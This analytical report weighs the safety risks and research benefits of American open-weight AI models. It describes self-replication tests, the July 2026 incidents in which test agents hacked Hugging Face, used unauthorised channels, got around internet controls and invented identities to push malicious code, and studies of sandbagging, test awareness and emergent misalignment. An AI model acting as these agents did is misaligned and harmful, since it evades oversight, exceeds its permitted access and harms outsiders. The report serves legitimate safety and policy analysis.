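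In 2024 METR used the term "rogue replication" for the threat from autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such an agent would need to get money or computing power, obtain the model weights, install itself on new machines and stay there when people try to remove it.

UK AISI tests these skills separately with RepliBench, a benchmark of 20 groups of simplified tasks. Its developers, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, concluded in 2025 that leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. On 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to UK AISI. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines.

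These scores do not show how close a model is to spreading in the real world, where an agent would have to complete harder versions of the tasks in sequence, undetected. UK AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself or would try to. *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025), a separate benchmark of open-weight and closed models, found that models had trouble retaining information over a long task and making decisions as a group of agents.

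In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research reported a test of the whole sequence. Each agent had to break into a computer on a test network and set up a working copy of a model there. The closed models could not copy their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba. The results leave out runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Access | Working copies | Success rate |
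|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open-weight | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 | 81% |

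Within a year, both companies' closed models went from almost never succeeding to succeeding at a substantial rate. The tie between Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 somewhat overstates Qwen's relative ability, because Qwen had to move only its own files, while GPT-5.4 had to move a much larger model. In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through three more computers in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. It needs only one data-centre chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

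Real networks would be much harder. The researchers built each target with one easy flaw, no defences, and chips that could run the model, and they gave the agent the target's address. Few servers on the internet have such chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding ones that an agent can reach and break into, a step they did not test.

Experts differ on how easily defenders would notice a model copying itself. Hintze argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) that the size of current models would make their covert spread easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Air and colleagues agree that large file transfers and new AI processes leave traces, but point out that legitimate AI work leaves the same traces. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while a 2024 industry report they cite puts the median time for organisations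 to discover an intrusion at ten days.

Hintze also notes that a model that copies its weights exactly does not evolve. A copy that escaped in 2026 would therefore fall further behind defenders' tools each year unless the agent switched to a newer model, which open-weight releases would make easy.

The evidence that models can spread is stronger than the evidence that they would try to without instructions. Air and colleagues report that UK AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. They also cite an experiment in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a computer cluster. In their own tests, a person always told the model to replicate. The most realistic case is therefore that someone launches a spreading agent on purpose and then cannot recall it, so that misuse leads to loss of control.

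Developers' policies give autonomous replication less weight than they once did. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI's framework no longer makes a release depend on it. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss covered only biology and hacking.

### Agents that nobody monitors

An agent can escape its operator's control without spreading. With enough access, it can do damage while pursuing an ordinary task. This requires less ability than self-replication and depends more on what Bengio and colleagues call the deployment environment: how important the connected systems are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do.

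Open weights increase the number of people who make these choices without supervision. SentinelLABS found 175,000 exposed computers running open models. This suggests that many operators take little care, but it does not show that any of the models acted against its operator's intentions.

Operators are also giving agents more power. UK AISI classified more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let the AI carry out transactions instead of only reading data. These figures do not separate open models from closed ones.

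Open-weight developers depend heavily on testing before release, yet Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. UK AISI found that even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier could deliberately do badly on a test when instructed to. It searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests for models that did so without being told to and found none, although its method could have missed some.

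### The July 2026 incidents

The clearest examples of agents going beyond their instructions come from laboratories' own tests. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching its datasets for answers that would help them pass a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The open-weight models that the site hosts had little to do with the choice of target.

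OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for other systems, on OpenAI's own network.

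The main model was an internal one, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said the model "was not intended for public use" and that only a small number of staff used it. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, which may help explain what it did.

OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the events. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also published a 91-page analysis, which OpenAI limited to the week from 7 to 13 July.

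UK AISI had a similar incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no harm from any of the actions.

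UK AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from these results. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. UK AISI also could not determine whether the agents had treated their targets as real.

Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems in pre-release tests, Axios reports. These incidents all involved models under test, not weights downloaded by outsiders. They do not show that publishing weights causes loss of control, and restrictions on open models would not have prevented them. If anything, they suggest that the first serious loss of control could happen inside a leading laboratory, which has the strongest models and often tests them with fewer safeguards.

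The incidents are still relevant to open weights because the agents attacked outsiders without being told to, and people were slow to notice. OpenAI missed the break-in for a week, and UK AISI's agents were active for up to three days before its security team detected them. OpenAI has far more security staff than most companies, so a small firm running a downloaded model might never detect a similar incident.

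The other five models in UK AISI's exercise, which accounted for 44 of the 122 runs, took none of the 19 actions. This suggests, but does not prove, that more capable agents are more likely to behave this way. UK AISI later found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by four to eight months, some could match the agents of July 2026 by about March 2027.

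### Published methods and time for safety work

Publishing a model can help other developers even if the model is harmless, because they can build on the weights or use the model for distillation. If rivals get closer, the leading companies may release sooner and test less. Bengio and colleagues say that companies may face pressure to invest less in safeguards that are costly or slow to develop.

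The evidence for this route is mostly indirect. The weights reveal a model's design but not its training data or the experiments behind it, and gpt-oss reportedly used only publicly known components. The best closed models are also ahead of the open ones, so leading companies learn little from an open release, though it helps those further behind, such as Moonshot.

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests despite pressure from DeepSeek R1, so competition does not always make developers less cautious. Open weights also help researchers study how to monitor and control AI systems, which could make up for some of the lost time.

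### How the two risks differ

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability required** | Enough to help with the steps a person cannot do alone | For the severe scenarios, long independent operation and the ability to evade countermeasures; much less for a damaging accident |
| **Need for the very best model** | Moderate, since attackers often prefer a cheap model that seldom refuses | High for the severe scenarios, because a weaker system would face stronger ones in defenders' hands |
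| **Number of relevant actors** | The few people who want to cause serious harm | Everyone who runs an agent, including people who mean well |
| **Reversibility** | Police can arrest attackers and victims can repair systems, but nobody can undo a pandemic | Very difficult or impossible, by definition |

The number of actors matters because a single mistake by any of them could cause a serious accident. As an illustration, if each of the 175,000 exposed computers independently had a one-in-100,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one that year would be about 83%. However, most of these computers probably run models too weak to do much damage.

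American and Chinese open-weight models are nearly equal in capability, which limits how much an American release adds to the danger from copies that nobody can shut down, just as it does for misuse. Air and colleagues needed only Chinese models to demonstrate self-replication, and Qwen3.6-27B is already small enough to run on a powerful home computer. An American model would add to this danger mainly if it were better at hacking or could run on many more machines.

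Because American and Chinese open-weight models are close in capability, an American release could reduce the risk from careless operators. Many of them would otherwise run a Chinese model, and in CAISI's tests, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were much more likely than agents built on American models to follow hidden malicious instructions. But a cheap American model might also attract people who would not have run an agent at all.

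Near-parity offers less protection on the third route, because developers at similar levels can learn from each other's releases. An American model that only matches Chinese ones in ability may still contain a design or training improvement that Chinese developers can use in their next generation.

### The case that misuse is the larger danger

Misuse does not require an AI system to develop harmful goals of its own, because people already want to break into computer systems and make weapons. A model that fails at long tasks can still help them, since they can correct its mistakes and do the parts it cannot. Attackers have used open-weight models, but there is no documented case of one escaping its operator's control.

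Open weights also increase misuse risk more than loss-of-control risk, because they free an attacker from safeguards and monitoring. An agent can act against its developer's intentions inside a laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did, even if its weights are never published. This fits Tse and colleagues' decision to leave loss of control out of their framework.

This case is strongest for today's models. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current AI systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control, because they could not operate independently for long enough. The July incidents weaken that judgement but do not overturn it. Agents combined several of the relevant abilities, including deception and the use of unauthorised channels, against real targets.

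### The case that loss of control is the larger danger

Supporters of this view can accept that misuse is more likely but worry that loss of control could be far worse, because people might never recover from it. A society can usually respond to an attack and pursue the people responsible, but a system that nobody can stop could go on causing harm.

The comparison then depends on very small probabilities. Suppose a misuse catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm and permanent loss of control would cause 10,000. If a release raises the yearly chance of a misuse catastrophe from 2% to 2.5%, it adds 0.5 units of expected harm. Raising the yearly chance of loss of control from 0.1% to 0.105% adds the same amount. Researchers cannot measure a change of one in 20,000, so two people can agree on all the available evidence and still rank the risks differently.

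The argument is stronger because developers cannot recall published weights. If researchers discover a dangerous tendency in an open-weight model after its release, perhaps only careful operators will act on the warning. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

An American open-weight release would add much loss-of-control risk only if the model were dangerous by itself even though defenders had stronger closed models, and if no equivalent Chinese model were already public. No American open-weight release up to December 2026 clearly meets those conditions. Misuse is therefore the more important risk for the releases that the plan might have influenced so far. That could change if open models become able to operate for long periods without help, particularly if Chinese releases slow down.

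### Open weights and the concentration of power

Some supporters of open weights worry more about a few actors controlling powerful AI than about many people having it. If a handful of companies or governments controlled the most capable systems, they could use them against everyone else, and outsiders would struggle to resist or even find out. Zuckerberg made a version of this argument when Meta returned to open releases in August 2026. UK AISI writes that releasing models openly "decentralises control over how they are used", and lists more competition, wider independent scrutiny and more diverse oversight among the benefits, though it also warns of misuse.

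This is an argument about safety as well as fairness. A company that loses control of its system, or deliberately abuses it, is more dangerous if nobody else has a comparable one. Independent organisations with capable models could look for the problem and defend themselves without the company's permission.

Open weights provide only part of that protection. The largest models still need expensive hardware, so companies that own data centres keep much of their advantage. The leading laboratories also have models that outsiders never see, including the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. Publishing an older or weaker model would not have given Hugging Face the same abilities.

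Wider distribution also increases the risk of loss of control. When more organisations can run a capable model, it is harder for any one of them to dominate, but it is also harder to get them all to stop if the model proves dangerous. People who fear abuse by a few powerful institutions will tend to accept that risk, while people who fear an uncontrollable system will not.

If Chinese open models are good enough that an American release adds little danger, the release also adds little to the spread of power among ordinary users. It can still give companies and governments that want open models an alternative to Chinese developers. The plan aimed to make American models global standards, which is a narrower goal than decentralisation. Achieving it would take some power away from individual companies while increasing the influence of the United States.

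## Safety research and defensive uses of American open models

Publishing a model's weights can also reduce risk by helping researchers understand AI systems and helping organisations defend themselves. But a benefit counts in the plan's favour, or a harm against it, only if the American release lets people do something they could not already do with a Chinese, older or closed model.

### What researchers need the weights for

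A paid service lets researchers send text to a model and read its answers. Four kinds of work need more than that:

- **Reading activations.** Activations are the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. They can contain information that never appears in the answer.
- **Altering activations.** Researchers can add a pattern to these numbers while the model is running, which they call steering, and see whether the answers change. This tests whether the pattern affects behaviour or merely accompanies it.
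- **Training a known flaw into a model.** Researchers who have created a flaw themselves can check whether an auditing method finds it. *AuditBench* (2026) did this with hidden behaviours in Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which seldom admitted to the behaviours when asked.
- **Exact replication.** Anyone with a saved copy can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas closed developers replace and retire theirs.

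Some closed developers sell fine-tuning, which allows a few experiments with flawed models, but customers cannot inspect the fine-tuned model's internals, which can matter a great deal. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tested models for bias by steering their activations, and often found a substantial amount where tests of inputs and outputs had shown little.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

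Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned too often that it might be in a test.

Heidari and her colleagues tested whether the activations of six open-weight models differ between real use and evaluation. They used 16 pairs of short prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference between the two sets of activations as a direction and scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed along it. They then checked whether the scores could separate real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. On their measure, where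 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer. These results may partly reflect differences in subject and style between benchmark questions and ordinary conversations.

Another AI model judged that at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of the difference, and the internal scores barely predicted which answers did. But steering the activations towards the "evaluator" side made remarks about the difference more common in the models where the researchers tried it. A tester who reads only what a model writes could therefore miss something that influences the answers.

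Four of the six models were American (two from Ai2, one from Google and one from Nvidia) and two were Chinese Qwen models. The main result held for both groups, so researchers could have found it with Chinese models alone. They could see when the distinction arose only in Ai2's Olmo 3 models, because Ai2 published copies from each stage of training. The distinction was present before any fine-tuning and became clearer after Ai2 trained the models on example conversations. Signs of awareness appeared in 0.9% of the larger Olmo model's answers before fine-tuning and in 6.1% at the end of training.

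### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers first reported this in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's closed GPT-4o on insecure computer code. The fine-tuned model suggested violence as a way to make quick money, for example. The researchers also found the effect in a Chinese open-weight Qwen model, so the discovery did not depend on American open weights.

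Open weights helped more with the follow-up work. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the problem, which gave them 104 altered models. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. They then tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the training. They measured each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

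> shift = (rate after training − rate before training) ÷ (1 − rate before training)

If a model deceives people in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, its shift is 0.5. The table gives the average shift across all datasets and kinds of misbehaviour.

| Model | Developer | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral (France) | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (US) | 0.306 |
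| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba (China) | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google (US) | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Google (US) | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba (China) | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google (US) | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba (China) | 0.001 |

Model size did not predict how badly the training affected a model. The two newest models did best, though Qwen3.8's result may reflect its unusual design, because the training method altered the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral also lost general ability, which may account for part of its high score. Domingues and colleagues ran each training only once, so small differences between models mean little.

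They also found a weakness in the standard test, which reduces misalignment to a single percentage based on answers to eight questions. Among pairs of altered models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the standard test even though they had become more discriminatory.

The French and Chinese models alone cover the whole range in the table, so they would have been enough to show that models vary widely. The American models doubled the number tested, which makes it less likely that the results reflect one company's methods. Gemma 4 was the only American model tested that came out after the plan, and it continued an established series.

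### Tracing a flaw to the training data

Ai2's models have been hardest to replace in research that depends on a developer's training data. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) examined OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. One stage of its training used 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The model refused harmful requests before this stage, but afterwards it complied about 7% of the time if the request ended with a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Ordinary safety tests would probably miss this because they seldom add such instructions.

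To find the cause, the researchers compared the activations produced by the better and worse answers in each pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the difference matched the change in the model's behaviour. Many of the top-ranked pairs were mislabelled, with an answer that complied with a harmful request marked as better than one that refused. An automated system had chosen the labels using another model's grades.

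Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model to check the explanation. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs cut harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut them by 78%. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 to have an AI model read them.

They chose OLMo 2 because they needed the training data, the code and a copy of the model from before the faulty stage, and they knew of no other recent, competitive family that published all three. A Qwen model could not have taken its place. But OLMo 2 came out before the plan, so this is evidence that fully open American models are valuable, not that the policy had an effect.

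Olmo 3, released in November 2025, extends this kind of work to models that reason step by step. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that researchers can trace the model's reasoning back to its training text. Ai2 released about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text for the main training stage, along with its code and copies of the model saved during training.

Published training data also helps researchers spot false progress. If a model has already seen a test's questions, an experiment may seem to teach it something it only recalled. Ettinger and colleagues describe cases in which training with meaningless rewards seemed to work as well as training with correct ones, probably for this reason. Researchers studying Qwen cannot search its training data for the test questions. Domingues and colleagues had the same difficulty and could not rule out that their models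 had seen some of the questions.

Other researchers can also reuse a model's published training procedure. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how writing about AI in a model's training data affects its behaviour, followed most of Olmo 3's fine-tuning procedure, using about 2.1 million example conversations and 150,000 preference pairs.

Ai2 gave up little ability for this transparency. In its own tests, the best 32-billion-weight Olmo model scored 78.1% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, ahead of Qwen3 32B at 70.9%, but 57.5% on graduate-level science questions, behind Qwen's 67.3%. Ai2 estimates that the original 32-billion-weight reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 chips, or about $2.75 million at $2 an hour per chip. Ai2 found other fully open models, including Switzerland's Apertus and Stanford's Marin, weaker.

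### What gpt-oss added

OpenAI published far less about gpt-oss than Ai2 did about Olmo 3. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), a study of 23 open models, compares models before and after fine-tuning, but it lists no version of gpt-oss from before fine-tuning. Alibaba had published such versions of several Qwen3 models. Retraining gpt-oss also takes an extra step because its weights are compressed. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which fine-tuned both gpt-oss and Qwen, first had to convert gpt-oss's weights to a larger format.

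The written reasoning of gpt-oss is useful for safety research. OpenAI says it did not directly train this reasoning to look acceptable, so it may be a more accurate record of how the model reached an answer. However, researchers could already read the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1.

gpt-oss also led to a pair of safety tools. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released two versions of gpt-oss that it had further trained to sort content according to written rules. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and needs retraining when the rules change. With these models, a website's staff can write a policy, such as a ban on fake product reviews, and the model reads the policy and a post together, then gives a verdict and its reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that the company uses a similar internal tool, and that in some recent launches it spent up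 to 16% of its total computing on this kind of safety reasoning.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports tests of whether each model could apply several policies to the same text without a mistake.

| Model | Texts judged correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
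| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

The smaller safeguard model matched OpenAI's flagship at this task. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and the flagship did slightly better on ToxicChat, a public benchmark. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that its models are too slow to check everything on a large platform.

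A month before the plan, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open models and safety, already listed open classifiers from Meta, Google and Nvidia. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in September 2025, a month before OpenAI's models. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used both Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's models to look for attempts to manipulate an AI system through the text it reads. It reports that one version of Qwen3Guard can check an answer while a model is still writing it. But Qwen3Guard sorts text into fixed categories, including "Politically Sensitive Topics", so OpenAI's models would better suit an organisation that wants its own definition of harm. Such an organisation could also write its policy into the instructions of an ordinary Qwen model, though the performance gap between gpt-oss and its safeguard versions suggests that this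 would work less well.

### Which open models researchers use

The best available count covers AI research in general, so the figures for safety papers may differ. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, used software to find 157,446 scientific papers, published from January 2023 to June 2026, that used language models in their research. The table gives the share of papers from the first half of 2026 that used each model family.

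| Model family | Country | Papers using only one family | Papers using several families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | China | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | US | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | China | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | US | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | France | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | US | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | China | 0.1% | 4.8% |

Almost a year after its release, researchers were using gpt-oss far less than Llama, which Meta had stopped updating and whose own share had fallen since 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025, the month OpenAI released gpt-oss, and led by more than 400 million in March 2026. Lambert also worked on Olmo 3.

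Much of Qwen's lead comes from researchers in China. Among papers that used a single model family and had no apparent link to China, Dunivin estimated that 9.2% used a Chinese open model and 18.5% used another open model, after adjusting for other differences between papers. Researchers elsewhere therefore still use American models, but mostly from families that were available before the plan.

### Defence by organisations that keep their data in-house

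Organisations that cannot send source code or network records to an outside company can still use an open-weight model to look for flaws in their software and examine suspicious files.

Tests of hacking ability give some idea of how useful a model would be to defenders, because finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it. gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1-0528 on both of CAISI's hacking benchmarks but was slightly worse at repairing software. The newer Chinese model GLM-5.2 later did much better at repair than either. For a defender willing to use Chinese models, gpt-oss therefore had only a small, temporary advantage. These are test results, and they do not show that any organisation suffered fewer break-ins by using these models.

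The choice of model also matters to defenders because security tools read text written by attackers, which may contain hidden instructions. In CAISI's simulations, agents built on R1-0528 were especially prone to obey such instructions. The gpt-oss models are also vulnerable to manipulation. When OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make a model break its operator's rules by saying a forbidden phrase, the larger gpt-oss model resisted 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%. Those rates are too low for a tool that can change an organisation's systems without a person's approval.

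American origin may matter most in government work, where agencies must consider the risk of backdoors in Chinese models. An agency that rules out Chinese models gains a great deal from a strong American one, even if a Chinese model is equally capable. The Energy Department's choice of an American company to build Genesis-Science-1 is consistent with a preference for American models, but one specially commissioned model is weak evidence of how readily agencies accept American open models in general.

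### The plan's programme for understanding AI

The AI Action Plan treats safety research separately from open models. According to AGORA's copy, the authors were concerned that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes it hard to rely on AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan recommended three measures:

- **A research programme.** The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, would lead it with CAISI and NSF. It would cover interpretability (understanding how models work inside), ways to control AI systems, and resistance to deliberate attacks.
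- **Priority in federal research funding.** The new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan would put these subjects first.
- **A hackathon.** Several departments would invite academics to test AI systems for security flaws, transparency and the effectiveness of controls on their use.

The Action Plan set no budget or deadline for any of them. The funding priority had made little visible progress by August 2026, since the strategic plan was apparently still overdue.

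The programme could increase the benefits of open models even if no new ones are released, because the academics it funds would need weights to study. But the plan does not require the models they study to be American or open. DARPA could arrange access to closed models for them, and would have good reason to if the military intended to use those models.

### Whether other models would serve as well

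Chinese models already serve most of this research. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1 as an example of a release that let independent researchers study a near-frontier model. Qwen models appear in nearly all the studies described above, usually beside American ones. The exceptions are work that needs a model's training data, for which Ai2's models are the strongest choice, and work for organisations that will not run Chinese software.

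Older and smaller models are often enough for safety research too. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, all with 7 to 9 billion weights and all published before the plan. Google had also released tools for breaking Gemma 2's activations into separate features, but the researchers had to train 60 such tools for the other two models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used only models of 7 to 14 billion weights because the researchers lacked the computing power for anything larger.

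Research on old models can give misleading results, however. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, the newest models reacted least to harmful training, so a researcher with only 2024 models would have overestimated the problem. Heidari and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are more aware of being tested, which researchers might miss if they studied only small models. Safety researchers therefore need a regular supply of new open models, though not necessarily the most capable ones.

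Vetted access is a more serious alternative. A closed developer could let approved researchers read and alter a model's activations on its own servers without releasing the weights. This would suit research on the most dangerous abilities, since the strongest models are closed.

It would also let the developer decide who does the research. If the developer insisted on approving researchers' reports on their work, as OpenAI did with METR, researchers might avoid looking for embarrassing results. The developer could also withdraw access or retire the model before anyone repeated the experiment. Dunivin counted about 32,000 papers in the first half of 2026 that used an open-weight model. Even if only a small fraction were about safety, a company would struggle to vet so many groups.

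Staged release, which Casper and colleagues discuss and Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, is a compromise. It delays research that requires model weights but does not prevent it.

The case for vetted access is strongest for very large models, because few academics could run them even if they had the weights. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) ran six open models, American and Chinese, on Princeton University's computers. The largest had 70 billion weights and needed four data-centre chips. Muse Spark Open has almost twelve times as many weights, and Ergo almost sixteen times. Researchers with access to a large cluster could still learn from models of that size, particularly about abilities that smaller models lack. But most of the safety research that open weights have made possible used models small enough to add little danger, so it is a weak argument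 for publishing the largest ones.

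## Whether official endorsement makes later restriction harder

Meta and Amazon published the weights of Muse Spark Open and Ergo without any federal test. A later government may decide that stronger models should not be released this way, and the 2025 plan could make it harder to restrict them. Agencies may hesitate to contradict a position the White House has taken in public. Companies that have invested in open models will lobby to protect them, and businesses that have built products on them will resist losing them. Opponents of a restriction might also cite the endorsement in court.

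However, companies would lobby against restrictions and customers would come to depend on open-weight models even without official encouragement. Resistance to restriction in 2026 counts against the plan only to the extent that the plan increased that resistance.

### American policy before the plan

American policy on open-weight models was already permissive before the Action Plan. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions. It advised the government to collect and assess more evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

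In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered model weights for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights, because American export regulations have long left published information uncontrolled. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so a stronger open release would have loosened the controls on closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would scrap the rule.

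The plan moved the government from tolerating open weights to encouraging them. It also left out NTIA's advice to watch for a point at which restriction would be justified. Current policy therefore has no test that a later official could use to decide when to restrict open weights, though the government could revive NTIA's approach.

### Controls on closed models within a year

The strongest evidence that the plan left the government free to restrict models later is the same administration's treatment of closed models in June 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order told agencies to design a framework in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Participation would be voluntary,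 and the order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licences or permits.

Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further, telling Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. The department had lifted the controls by about 1 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

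Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, who had worked on the plan, calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The article adds that Trump's supporters may regret officials having this much discretion if Democrats win the presidency in 2028.

The White House reversed itself quickly on closed models and could do the same on open ones. But the Commerce Department's order worked only because Anthropic could switch its models off, which OpenAI could not have done with gpt-oss. The Biden rule already controlled closed weights and exempted published ones, so the lighter treatment of open models predates the plan.

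### Kimi K3 and the proposal to ban Chinese models

The first serious push to restrict open weights after the plan targeted Chinese models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, making it the largest open-weight model so far, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). On 20 July, Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the model had revived earlier efforts inside the administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models.

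US efforts to restrict Chinese open models began around the time of the plan. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department had drafted rules against these models as early as summer 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked them. Officials also considered putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies that host Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability.

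The plan's endorsement of open models did not stop the Commerce Department from drafting restrictions, though it may have helped the advisers who opposed them. Those advisers had other reasons to object, and The Decoder attributes the later revival of the restrictions to Kimi K3 and to staff changes at the White House. If so, whether the endorsement protected open models depended largely on who held the relevant jobs.

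Supporters of a ban can point to security problems that a company might not notice. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative research organisation, cites a June 2026 finding by the consultancy Booz Allen that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The institute acknowledges that nobody has publicly shown a backdoor planted by the Chinese state.

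The main obstacle to a ban was that American companies already used the models. Open-weight models received 60% of American requests, measured in tokens, on the routing service OpenRouter in August 2026, according to Uren's article on the House committees' November report. Most of those models were Chinese. The 60% figure leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. The Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups, called a ban an "existential threat" to hundreds of companies, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

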